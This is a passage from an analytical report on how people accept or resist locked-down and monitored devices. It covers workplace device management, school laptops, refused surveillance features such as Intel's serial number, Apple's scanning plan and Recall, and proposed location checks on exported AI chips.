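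Maddocks thought that American schools' demand for online tests also helped Chromebooks, since a school can make a Chromebook show nothing but the test. He gave weaker demand for such tests elsewhere as one reason why the United States accounted for 91% of Chromebook sales at the time. British schools each buy their own equipment, so they were less likely to all use the same type of laptop.

### How an administrator controls a device

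Management begins with enrollment, which ties a device to an organization. A company or school usually registers the serial numbers of its devices with Apple, Google or Microsoft. When someone first turns a device on, it contacts the registration server, which identifies its organization, and downloads that organization's rules. Erasing the device doesn't remove it from management, because it contacts the server again the next time it starts.

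The administrator can then install and remove apps, allow only those on a list, require a long password, turn off the camera, and lock or erase a lost device remotely. An administrator can see less than many people imagine. Around 2015, an executive at MobileIron, which sold management software, told SHRM, a professional body for human-resources managers, that an employer could typically see a managed iPhone's model, phone number, location, installed apps and company email, but not text messages, photos or personal email. The employer could see web activity only if the traffic went through the company's network.

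Separate security software on work laptops often collects much more, including the websites an employee visits and the programs they use. Some of it can also read encrypted web traffic. The employer adds its own certificate to the laptop's list of trusted certificates, so a company server can stand in for any website, decrypt the traffic, inspect it, and encrypt it again before passing it on. Stegman, Trottier and colleagues (2022), in *My Privacy for their Security*, interviewed three employees who had discovered an added certificate on their own, one of them while trying to work out why a connection kept failing.

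When employees began using their own phones for work, many employers managed the whole phone. An administrator who erased a lost phone could delete the owner's family photos along with the company's files. IT Business Edge's *Survey Exposes Concerns About Employee Privacy for BYOD* warned that this could happen even if the owner had only connected the phone to company email, and that many employees had no idea. ("BYOD" stands for "bring your own device".)

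A work profile avoids most of this because it gives the employer control of only part of an employee's phone, rather than the whole device, as with a company-issued laptop. Android keeps the employer's apps and data in a separate, encrypted part of the phone. The employer decides which apps may run there and can erase that part, but can't see the owner's private apps or photos. The employer can still require a screen lock. The owner can switch the profile off in the evening, or delete it and lose access to work. Apple offers a similar separation on iPhones.

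### How employees respond

Employees have objected most when employers wanted to manage their personal phones. In a Harris survey reported by eWeek, 82% of respondents said management software invades their privacy if it lets an employer track their location. In a later Harris poll of more than 3,500 workers in six countries, 61% trusted their employer to keep their personal data private, according to CIO's *BYOD users worry employers can't keep private data safe*. About half would be uncomfortable if their employer saw their personal emails, contacts and texts.

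Some employees refused to enroll in phone-management schemes. *BYOD Security Issues Cause Headaches for Employees, IT Pros* (Eddy, 2015) reports a survey by the security company Bitglass in which 40% of security administrators had stayed out of the schemes they enforced on everyone else. Bitglass sold an alternative to such schemes, so it had a commercial interest in this finding. An industry executive quoted in eWeek's *BYOD Security Management Still an Issue for Businesses* said that companies "all too often" let employees bypass the controls when they pushed back. A company that reports few complaints may therefore have exempted the people who complained.

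These surveys are about a decade old, and work profiles have since removed some of the reasons for refusing. *BYOD Security* (2022), an Australian study, found that employees generally accepted monitoring and other security rules as long as they affected only their work apps.

Stegman and colleagues surveyed 258 employees in Canada and the United States about security software on both kinds of device. When using the software, 32% were concerned about their privacy, 38% were neutral and 29% were unconcerned. Most respondents came from the researchers' LinkedIn and Facebook contacts, and 71% had studied or worked in IT, so they probably knew more about such software than most employees.

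The researchers also interviewed 22 people from the survey, first asking what they thought their software collected and then telling them what its maker advertised. Thirteen had underestimated it. Five people used the same product and thought it was only a VPN, a tool for connecting securely to the company's network, when it could also record which programs they used and inspect their web traffic. After hearing what their software's maker advertised, 11 of the 22 were concerned and two somewhat concerned. That proportion is much higher than in the survey, but it doesn't show that the information made people worry, because the researchers had deliberately picked people with a range of opinions. Of the interviewees, 36% had already been dissatisfied with their privacy controls, compared with 9% in the full survey.

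Workers can also overestimate how much of their personal data an employer can see on their phones. SHRM's *Personal Cellphone Privacy at Work* reports that MobileIron found this in a 2013 survey of 2,997 workers in the United States, Britain and Germany. So some employees accept or resist monitoring because they are mistaken about what their employer can see.

More than half of Stegman's interviewees had changed their behavior because of the software, ten of them significantly. They browsed on their own phones, kept personal files off the work laptop or avoided saving private passwords on it. Those who had the software on a personal device for work access always turned it off when they finished. One participant said they would rather not have the software at all, "but I do want my job".

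### Unapproved AI tools

Employees have long used software their IT department never approved, and AI chatbots have made this very common. Employers have good reasons to object. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded confidential source code to a public chatbot (*Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026).

The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, and 58% of them used AI at work, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. But people break rules for many reasons, and someone who pastes a customer's name into an approved chatbot isn't rejecting a locked-down computer.

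Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed 1,005 workers at large American companies. Boston 25 News' *79% of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI* reports that 26% of them worked somewhere that restricted or blocked certain AI tools and had used a personal device or account to reach those tools anyway. That is a share of all the workers surveyed, including those whose employers had no such restrictions. If half of the workers faced restrictions, about 52% of that half got around them this way.

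Most of these people, like most jailbreakers, seem to have wanted something specific rather than to defend a principle. Among those who used personal AI accounts for work, 53% preferred their own tool and 39% said getting one from their employer was too slow or difficult. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and partially sighted software professionals, some of whom had more at stake because they feared falling behind without AI. Three of them used it on a personal laptop and kept it off their work devices.

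Deloitte found that 17% of British workers use their own money to pay for at least one AI tool for work, spending a total of £958 million, according to ITPro's *Workers are so keen on using AI at work*. With about 34 million people in work, that is roughly £165 per paying worker. Some employers don't mind, but 31% of workers said they used AI without their employer's knowledge.

Employers rarely use the controls they have. DNSFilter, a company that filters web traffic, handled 3.4 billion requests to AI tools from more than 43,000 North American organizations in August 2026. Help Net Security's *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control* (2026) reports that only 0.75% were blocked. Many of the organizations may have decided to allow AI. The figure also excludes people who used a phone because they knew the office network would block a chatbot. Still, the low rate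 suggests that much of employees' acceptance of managed computers depends on administrators not enforcing every restriction they could.

### Complaints about school laptops

Pupils have less power than employees to refuse a managed computer, and the best-known dispute over one went to court. The laptops that photographed pupils in their homes, one of Doctorow's examples, belonged to the Lower Merion School District in Pennsylvania. The district's software for finding missing laptops could take pictures through the webcam. In 2010 the family of Blake Robbins, a pupil, sued after an assistant principal confronted him with a picture from his bedroom. The district stopped using the feature and paid $610,000 to settle his case and another pupil's. Families who accepted a laptop for homework had not agreed to photographs in bedrooms, and most didn't know the district could take any.

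Recent reversals have had a different cause. In December 2025, McPherson Middle School in Kansas asked all 480 pupils to hand back the Chromebooks they had been taking home. Singer, in *Chromebook remorse*, describes how the school had first tightened the controls by blocking YouTube and Spotify, then stopping pupils from messaging each other through school email. Children kept playing games and bullying one another, and some teachers spent so much time policing the laptops that it interfered with teaching. The school now keeps the Chromebooks in classroom carts. Thompson (2026), in *Bartlesville Sixth Graders Will No Longer Receive Individual Chromebooks*, reports that a district in Bartlesville, Oklahoma, stopped issuing them to sixth graders for similar reasons.

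These schools found that managing the laptops didn't restrict them enough. Some politicians want closer monitoring, too. Utah passed a law requiring schools to let parents see which websites their children visit on school devices and for how long. Parents and teachers may well approve of monitoring that a 13-year-old would hate, so a school's purchases and policy changes don't show what its students think.

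In Memphis, by contrast, parents wanted more devices. Before classes began in August 2026, the school district stopped giving every pupil one, and parents complained. In November, district leaders proposed spending $22 million on 25,000 laptops for high schools and 1,500 for their teachers, according to Chalkbeat's *Memphis district proposes buying 25,000 more student laptops after parent backlash* (2026). That comes to about $830 each, including a warranty from Apple, nearly four times the $225 McPherson paid for each Chromebook in 2016. The parents wanted laptops for lessons and tests, and they evidently much preferred managed laptops to none.

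### Whether daily use means acceptance

Buying a locked phone is weak evidence that someone likes the lock, and keeping a job that comes with a managed laptop is weaker still. Suppose that, apart from the monitoring, a woman's job is worth $5,000 a year more to her than the next best one. She will keep it even if she would pay $4,000 a year to be rid of the monitoring. Apart from the lock, an iPhone may be worth only a few hundred dollars more to a buyer than its rival, so someone who would pay more than that to avoid the lock would choose the rival. Most pupils can't turn down the school's laptop, so their use of it isn't evidence of how much they dislike the restrictions.

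People's behavior is more informative when they can easily refuse. Many accept an employer's control of a work computer but resist or limit the same control on their own devices. Stegman's interviewees who weren't worried about monitoring often explained that the laptop belonged to the company. The employer also pays for the hours they spend on it and would have to deal with the consequences if criminals broke into it.

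Restrictions on a work computer are much easier to tolerate for people who also have a private device. Someone who can shop, date and look for another job on their own phone gives up little when the work laptop blocks those websites. But some people use their work devices for personal tasks too. In a survey of 900 readers of the security company Malwarebytes, which Stegman and colleagues cite, 53% had used a work device for personal email and 38% had shopped on one. A pupil whose family can't afford a computer may have no private alternative to the school's.

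Acceptance also depends on who is watching and why. Even the interviewees who distrusted their employer understood why it collected data for security, and they mainly wanted it to be open about what it collected. Employees are more hostile to software that measures how hard they work, although it may record the same websites and programs. About half opposed it in earlier surveys. People may still refuse to give up control of something they own, even to a known authority with a good purpose. In Bitglass's survey, two in five administrators kept phone management off their own phones, although they understood its purpose well.

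## When users refused: chips and software that identify or scan

Locked phones and managed laptops limit what people can run. Some chips and programs go further and identify the user, record what they do, or report it to someone else. Between 1999 and 2024, Intel, Microsoft and Apple each announced functions of this kind, then withdrew or weakened them after protests. The European Union has argued about another such function for more than four years. People have let antivirus scanners read their files and automatic updates rewrite their software with far less complaint.

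### Intel's serial number

In January 1999, Intel was about to release the Pentium III, a PC processor with a unique number that software could read. Intel said the number could help companies keep track of their computers and add to the security of passwords and user names (The Register, 2000).

Privacy groups called for a boycott, with a parody logo that read "Big Brother Inside". In the ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*, the group's Barry Steinhardt compared the number to a Social Security number and warned, "It will follow you through cyberspace." Gladman (1999), in *The Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number*, worried about people who use pseudonyms to speak freely under repressive governments. They could lose that protection if the same serial number connected a pseudonym to their other names. But according to a PC maker's manual on ManualsLib, a website couldn't read the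 number unless the owner downloaded a program for that purpose.

Intel gave way in stages, first offering a program to switch the number off, then saying it would stay off until the owner switched it on. In February, Intel said only that many makers of home PCs were shipping them with the number off, and that the setting was not an issue for corporate customers. Junkbusters, a group leading the boycott, accused Intel of deceiving the public, according to CNNMoney's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999).

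The Newtown Bee reported that an Arizona legislator planned a bill to ban sales of the Pentium III in the state, although Sun Microsystems already put serial numbers in its own processors. The European Parliament also considered legal measures, according to *Pentium III launched Feb 28, 1999*. Intel left the serial number out of the Pentium 4, released in late 2000.

### Palladium

Microsoft (2002) presented Palladium, part of the "trusted computing" movement that Stallman attacked, as a way to make PCs more trustworthy. CRN's *Microsoft: Palladium Fears Are Based On Rumor, Speculation* describes a security processor on the motherboard and a protected part of Windows called the Nexus. Programs running there could hide their data from viruses, but also from the computer's owner, and could use remote attestation. A bank might use these features to protect an account, and a film studio might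 use them to prevent copying.

*`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003) argued that trusted computing would make computers more trustworthy for software companies but less so for the computers' owners. EPIC, an American privacy group, warned that Microsoft could become the gatekeeper of people's identities online. *Palladium* (Bragg, 2003) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who liked much of the design but feared a future in which "our computers are no longer our computers".

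Microsoft replied that the fears were based on rumor and said it would ship Palladium switched off. It dropped the name in January 2003 and never released most of the system, but Windows Vista included BitLocker, which encrypts a PC's disk and can keep the key in a security chip. Remote attestation, which many critics had feared, later came to Android phones through systems such as Play Integrity and drew much less protest.

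### Apple's photo scanning

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for child sexual abuse material when uploading them to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo and compare it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Unlike the fingerprints used to sign programs, these were designed to still match after an image was resized or compressed. Apple's staff would review suspected matches and report confirmed ones, according to Cult of Mac.

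The EFF campaigned against Apple's plan to check iOS devices for child abuse images as a first step towards wider surveillance and censorship, and some Apple employees objected too. Other companies already scanned photos, but only after people had uploaded them, as Silicon UK's *Apple Abandons Plan To Check iOS Devices For Child Abuse Images* noted. Hal Abelson and other security researchers argued in *Bugs in our pockets* (2021) that scanning everyone's devices was like wiretapping everyone instead of only suspects. A government could also demand that Apple add other images to the list, such as a banned political cartoon. An iPhone runs only Apple's system software, so its owner couldn't have removed the scanner, but could have avoided it by turning off iCloud Photos.

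Levy and Robinson, then British intelligence officials, defended this kind of scanning in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022). They argued that safeguards could reduce many of the risks and that critics should judge the whole system in which a scanner operates.

Apple postponed the plan on September 3, 2021, and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also announced full encryption for iCloud backups. It kept Communication Safety, an optional tool that helps parents protect children from sexually explicit pictures. In 2023 Erik Neuenschwander, who had defended the App Store lock, explained the decision to a child-safety group, saying that scanning could give data thieves new openings and lead to "bulk surveillance", according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). Apple's critics had made much the same argument two years earlier.

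### Recall

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for a new class of PCs. Recall takes frequent screenshots so that the owner can search for anything they have seen. The screenshots stay on the PC, but a thief or malware might find months of private messages and bank statements in one place. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft makes Windows' Recall feature opt-in following cybersecurity concerns* (2024) reported that security researchers criticized Recall and British regulators began asking questions.

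On June 7, Microsoft said that Recall would stay off unless the owner turned it on. Owners would also have to prove their identity, for example with a fingerprint, before the PC would decrypt the pictures and let them search, according to CRN's *Microsoft Makes Security, Privacy Changes To Recall Feature For Copilot+ PCs*. A week later Microsoft paused the release. In September it published a new design in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) and said owners would be able to remove Recall completely. It released Recall in April 2025, still off by default.

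### The EU's plan to scan messages

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to look for child abuse material and grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, an order could last up to 24 months for abuse material and 12 for grooming. It could cover services with end-to-end encryption, whose operators can't read the messages they carry. Such a service could comply by scanning messages on the user's phone before encrypting them, much as Apple had planned to do with photos.

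Digital-rights groups and scientists have opposed the plan throughout. More than 600 experts from 34 countries signed an open letter in December 2026, the fifth since July 2023, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. The signatories say nobody can currently build a detector for new abuse images or grooming that has an error rate below a few percent.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem. Suppose people send 100 million photos a day and 1,000 of them show abuse. A scanner that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 900 correct alerts and about a million false ones, so only about one alert in 1,100 would be right. Matching photos against known abuse images should cause far fewer mistakes, although the letter disputes the reliability of that method too. An official at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, replies that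 limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake because there is so much abuse material.

Lawmakers have gradually narrowed the plan. The European Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its version in November 2023. In October 2025, Denmark, then chairing the Council of national governments, proposed dropping compulsory scanning. By October 2026, both the Parliament and the Council opposed scanning encrypted messages on people's devices, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, but still disagreed about whether authorities could compel services to scan other content.

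Companies had meanwhile been voluntarily scanning unencrypted messages under a temporary exemption from EU privacy law. On March 26, 2026, the Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The exemption ended on April 3, despite a warning from the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, about the effect on investigations. In July the EU adopted a new exemption, which lasts until April 2028 and excludes encrypted messages, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026). The text in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) acknowledges that even voluntary scanning interferes with every user's right to privacy.

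By early December, negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out of the permanent law too, as *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports. They hadn't agreed whether companies may look for new images and grooming as well as known images. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that the Parliament wants to limit scanning to specific targets and require a judge's approval, which the Commission and Council oppose. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that campaigners fear the last round of talks, due on December 8, could bring back more surveillance.

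### Similar functions that people accepted

Windows includes Defender, a malware scanner, and SmartScreen, which checks downloads and websites. Both are on by default, according to Neowin. They inspect what people open and send Microsoft some web addresses and suspicious files, but this did not lead to a boycott.

Since 2021, Windows 11 has officially required a security chip called a TPM 2.0, which stores encryption keys and can record what software the PC started. Each chip has a unique built-in key, so it could identify a PC as well as Intel's number did. However, its designers provided ways to prove facts about the PC without revealing that key. Owners complained about the requirement, mostly because it excluded older PCs that still worked. TechPowerUp lists the chip among the requirements for Recall, a feature that people opposed even though they had largely accepted the chip.

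Automatic updates are more powerful than any of these functions, because the manufacturer can use them to add almost anything to a device, including a scanner. When Windows 10 began installing updates on home PCs with no permanent way to refuse them, people complained mainly about unwanted restarts and updates that broke things.

### What separates the two groups

Four differences might explain why people opposed some functions and accepted others. The table also includes photo scanning on companies' own servers, which Microsoft, Google and Meta had done for years before Apple proposed doing it on the phone.

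| Function | Reception | Data leaves the device | Benefits the user | On by default | Room to widen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's serial number | Opposed | If a program sends it | Slightly | At first | More websites could demand it |
| Palladium | Opposed | Yes, for attestation | Partly | No | More services could demand proof |
| Apple's photo scanning | Opposed | Yes, with the uploaded photo | No | Yes, for iCloud Photos | A longer list of images |
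| Recall | Opposed | No | Yes | At first | An update could share the pictures |
| EU scanning orders | Opposed | Yes, in reports of suspected abuse | No | Compulsory | New kinds of content |
| Malware scanning | Accepted | Yes, in part | Yes | Yes | A broader definition of malware |
| Windows 11 security chip | Mostly accepted | Only for attestation | Partly | Yes | More services could demand proof |
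| Automatic updates | Mostly accepted | Yes, details of the device | Yes | Yes | Almost unlimited |
| Photo scanning on servers | Mostly accepted | The user has already uploaded it | No | Yes | A longer list of images |

Whether data leaves the device doesn't distinguish the features users refused from those they accepted. Recall kept its pictures on the PC and still caused an outcry, while malware scanners send data to Microsoft every day. The default setting doesn't distinguish them either, since Microsoft planned to ship Palladium switched off and the accepted features are all on. Changing the default is still a useful concession. It helped Microsoft release Recall, although it didn't overcome opposition to Intel's processor serial number.

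Critics of Apple and the EU worried most about how scanning might expand. But a company could expand any function in the table, and automatic updates have the fewest limits. People seem to object to this danger only when they can easily name the next step, such as a government adding political images to Apple's list.

Lack of benefit to the user explains the refusals better, but Recall is an exception because it was meant to help the PC's owner. A slightly different explanation would also cover Recall: users refuse functions that produce information somebody could use against them. Recall keeps a record of the user's activity that a thief or a jealous partner could read, Intel's number could link a person's pseudonyms, and Apple's scanner could lead to a police report. A malware scanner searches the same files, but for something that harms their owner.

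Photo scanning on servers doesn't fit this explanation, since it can also lead to a police report. People may tolerate it because the files are on a company's computers, just as employees tolerate monitoring on an employer's laptop. The security chip is also a partial exception, because a service can use attestation to refuse access to the chip's owner. But most owners notice only that the chip protects their disk, if they notice it at all. An explanation that fits nine past cases is easy to find, so a prediction about a new function would be a stronger test.

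### Who did the refusing

Ordinary buyers had little chance to refuse most of these functions because the companies dropped or changed them before release. Apple dropped its scanner before any iPhone used it. Microsoft never released Palladium as planned, and it redesigned Recall before selling PCs with it. Most objections came from campaigners, security researchers, regulators and a few politicians. In 2021, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American child-protection organization, called the scanner's opponents "screeching voices of the minority" in an internal memo to Apple's team.

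Polls suggest that opponents of scanning for child abuse material were a minority. In the European Commission's *Flash Eurobarometer 532* (2023), a survey of more than 26,000 people in all 27 EU countries, 78% supported the proposed law. Even for encrypted messages, 83% supported detection on platforms with a significant risk of abuse. In Britain, 73% of 1,723 adults backed a similar power, according to the NSPCC's *Public backs action to prevent child abuse in private messaging*.

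The Commission's survey asked about a law the Commission had proposed, and the NSPCC is a child-protection charity. Patrick Breyer, a German politician who campaigned against the law, objects that the Commission never told respondents that error-prone software would search everyone's private messages. In a poll Breyer published, 72% opposed such searches. If that figure and the Commission's 83% described the same population, at least 55% of people would support detection in encrypted messages but oppose searching all private messages. Many people probably have no settled view, or picture suspects' messages when answering one question and their own when answering the other.

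In *Attitudes towards Client-Side Scanning for CSAM, Terrorism, Drug Trafficking, Drug Use*, Geierhaas, Otto and colleagues (2023) asked more neutral questions. They gave descriptions of software that would search people's images or text messages to a broadly representative sample of 1,062 German adults. The descriptions varied in where the scan took place and who investigated suspicious results. Respondents rated the use of each version to combat five crimes.

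| Crime | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Child abuse | 65.2% |
| Terrorism | 61.2% |
| Drug trafficking | 50.7% |
| Tax evasion | 38.0% |
| Drug use | 33.3% |

Respondents found scanning a person's own device about as acceptable as scanning cloud storage (the odds of a more favorable answer differed by only 6%), although on-device scanning was the experts' main complaint about Apple's plan. Respondents cared more about who investigated. The odds of a favorable answer were 87% higher for a law-enforcement agency than for a private company. People with computer skills were only slightly more opposed than others.

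Geierhaas and colleagues also tested whether arguments would change people's minds. Before answering, one randomly chosen group read that critics call such software mass surveillance, that its use could expand, and that errors could make innocent people suspects. Its members approved in 48% of their answers, compared with 51% in a group that read only a neutral description. That difference could be due to chance, so the missing warnings Breyer complained about probably don't explain much of the gap between the polls.

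Yet many Germans shared the experts' fear of misuse. Of those who approved of scanning in at least one case, 55% were worried about misuse, or about 44% of the whole sample. About one in nine respondents rejected scanning in every case. West Germans were more favorable than East Germans, whose region was a police state until 1989.

People who approve of scanning for child abuse therefore don't necessarily approve of scanning in general. In a survey conducted the month Apple announced its plan, fewer than three in ten Americans accepted warrantless government analysis of internet activity to monitor threats, according to AP-NORC's *Opposition to U.S. government surveillance grows* (2021). If Apple's scanner had later begun to look for drug use, about half of the Germans who approved of it at first might have changed their minds when it was already on their phones.

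A determined minority may have prevailed partly because none of these functions earned the companies much money directly, unlike Apple's lock on the App Store. Campaigners also had time to organize because the companies announced their plans in advance. They would have had much more trouble stopping a function that arrived unannounced in an automatic update.

The polls can't show how people would behave if they had to live with a scanner. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that, in research on online age checks, a person's opinion of a technology may differ from their willingness to use it. Someone who told the Commission's interviewers that they supported scanning might still switch to another messaging app after a scanner wrongly flagged a picture of their child in the bath.

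## What the record predicts for oversight of computation

The chips that train the largest AI models sit in data centers, and few people will ever own one. Governments have begun to ask who uses these chips and where they are, and some researchers want ways to check what the chips are running. Most phone owners seem either not to mind that their phones are locked down or not to know it, so their behavior is a weak guide to how anyone would react to government oversight.

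### What governments and researchers propose

The lightest kind of computation oversight makes companies report very large training runs, in which an AI model learns from data. The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that large providers of computing power should also tell their own country's regulators where their AI data centers are.

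Governments can also require cloud companies to check who their customers are. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, does this through export controls. Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data center needs a license if they know the data center will rent a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule applies to data centers anywhere in the world and can cover chips already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects data centers to find out who owns their customers. Suppliers must treat a data center's refusal to share this information as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that data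 centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license.

The rule sets its threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. That equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. For 16-bit numbers, the threshold is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Chips running at 40% of that peak would need almost 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The American rule therefore applies to customers who rent far less computing power than the largest AI developers use, but no home computer comes near its threshold. A top gaming card from 2022 scores about 5,300, so it would take more than 2,000 of them to reach it.

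The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. BIS had also asked Congress for new powers. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to grant them, but it stalled in the Senate.

Other proposals concern the chips themselves. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for checks that could be in place within about a year. They distinguish between checking where chips are, who uses them and for what purpose, and suggest that BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could do this.

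The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of detecting whether exported AI chips have ended up in China or another country under a US arms embargo. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), committee chair Brian Mast said that exporters need confidence that the chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". The committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add it to the annual defense bill with few changes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet voted on the final package on December 4, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

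### What the chip checks would reveal

The version of the Chip Security Act that its sponsor offered in June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give companies several ways to comply. They could let auditors count the chips on site or test a chip's location by timing its replies to messages. A trusted company could also certify that it still had all its chips.

The timing test works like a bank's remote attestation, except that a trusted server in a known location also measures how long the chip takes to sign and return the random number. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 km of the server. If that server is in Singapore, the chip can't be on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 km away, because the round trip would take at least 20 milliseconds.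 But a slow reply doesn't prove that anyone has smuggled the chip, because a busy network can also cause a delay.

Huizenga's text does not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches, location-based blocks, or hardware changes, but it does not forbid the department from requiring them either. It leaves out chips inside the United States and chips not designed or marketed for data centers. It also has the department study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of the chips and lets the department require stronger mechanisms later, so critics have some grounds to worry that the checks could expand.

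The most intrusive proposals would have chips report on their workloads or limit them. A chip could compute and sign a fingerprint of the program it had loaded, and an inspector could check that fingerprint against the program the company had declared, without needing to see the company's data. A chip could also slow down unless it regularly received a new license, signed by whoever held the right key. The iPhone checks the same kind of signature before it runs an app. Neither the remote-access rule nor the Chip Security Act requires chips to report on their workloads or limit them.

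Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, already offers part of the technology in a free service called Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia, a program on the customer's servers collects measurements of each chip's built-in software and settings. The chip signs them with a certificate that leads back to Nvidia, and an Nvidia server checks them against the expected values. The program also collects data such as temperature, power use and how busy the chips are, but not the customer's prompts or training data. Customers can check this by reading the source code.

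Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as an "opt-in" tool for spotting overheated chips. By November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, with preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require the service for all "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. To help catch smugglers, these customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

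### How these proposals differ from a phone lock

| | Phone lock | Customer checks | Location checks | Limits on workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears it | Every owner | Cloud companies and their customers | Data centers abroad | Anyone who runs the chip |
| Who benefits | The owner, and the manufacturer's revenue | Mainly the country that sets the rule | Mainly the country that exports the chip | The public, if the limits prevent harm |
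| Who holds the keys | Apple, Google or the phone's maker | Nobody needs a key, but cloud companies hold the records | The chipmaker, while the government can keep a list of locations | Undecided: a company, a government or several governments |
| Whether exit exists | Another phone, or a setting on Android | Owning chips, or renting less | Chips from another country | Chips from another country |
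| Whether anyone sees private content | Not through the signature check | No, but they learn who the customer is | No | Depends on the design |

Unlike phone owners, those burdened by chip checks would mostly be companies with lawyers, some of them backed by governments. A small cloud company in Malaysia can expect more questions than the largest American cloud companies, which might have the least trouble because the Chip Security Act exempts their chips at home and may let them certify their own chips abroad.

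### The case that phones are a good precedent

Chip checks would be less noticeable than the lock on a phone. An iPhone owner may notice the lock when a favorite game disappears, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can't tell whether the chip that produced the answer has passed a location check. If most people are indifferent to restrictions on their own phones, they will probably be indifferent to restrictions on chips in a data center in another country.

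Few of the businesses that rent computing power may want to leave a locked-down system, either. A hospital that uses AI to read X-rays has no obvious reason to want a chip that can't verify its location. Even when people have a reason to leave a default, a few extra steps put many of them off, as Epic found with its iPhone store.

Employees seem to tolerate monitoring on a work laptop because it belongs to their employer, and cloud customers also use machines that belong to somebody else. Government involvement doesn't necessarily put people off, since Geierhaas and colleagues found that the Germans they surveyed preferred law enforcement to private companies as investigators.

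### The case that they are not

iPhone users get protection from malware in return for accepting a locked-down phone. A data center in Malaysia gains little from proving to the US government that its chips haven't moved, apart from permission to buy more of them, so its acceptance of tracking lasts only as long as the chips' technological lead. Suppose a tracked chip is worth $10,000 more to a buyer than an untracked rival, and the buyer would pay $3,000 to avoid the tracking. The buyer will accept the tracking until the rival closes more than $7,000 of the gap.

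State control could also do more harm than a company's control. When Apple rejects a game, its customers lose access to that game, but a government that could switch off another country's AI chips might stop that country's companies, laboratories and perhaps hospitals from working. It could also threaten to do so in a trade dispute. Few governments would accept that risk just because their citizens accept the App Store.

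In Stallman's example, people keep using locked machines because nobody wants to be the first to leave. A rival government has an option that phone owners lack, because it can pay for an alternative and order its companies to switch together. One large country's refusal could therefore matter more than complaints from millions of phone owners.

Both cases seem right, but about different groups. Phones are a fairly good precedent for how the general public will react to rules on data centers, because the public will hardly see those rules, but a poor one for how the companies and governments that have to comply will react.

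### Nvidia's objections, and its change of course

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), Nvidia opposed proposals for chips that someone could disable remotely. It argued that hackers could use the same mechanism, so one flaw could endanger hospitals, air traffic control and everything else that relies on its chips. It cited the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while letting officials decrypt them. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and Nvidia says the backdoor undermined users' confidence.

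Nvidia also rejected the comparison some supporters of kill switches had made with "find my phone" and remote wiping, which people accept on their phones. It replied that those features are optional and the user controls them, whereas a kill switch would be like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

This is a strong argument against remote disabling but a much weaker one against location checks, because a chip that signs a random number doesn't let anyone turn it off. Nvidia also had a financial reason to resist, since many of its customers were abroad and some were in China. Still, its main test for acceptable software was whether the user knew about it and consented, and its own service, Fleet Intelligence, now meets that test less well. A neocloud outside the United States will know that the service is running, but can't refuse it and remain an Nvidia customer in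 good standing.

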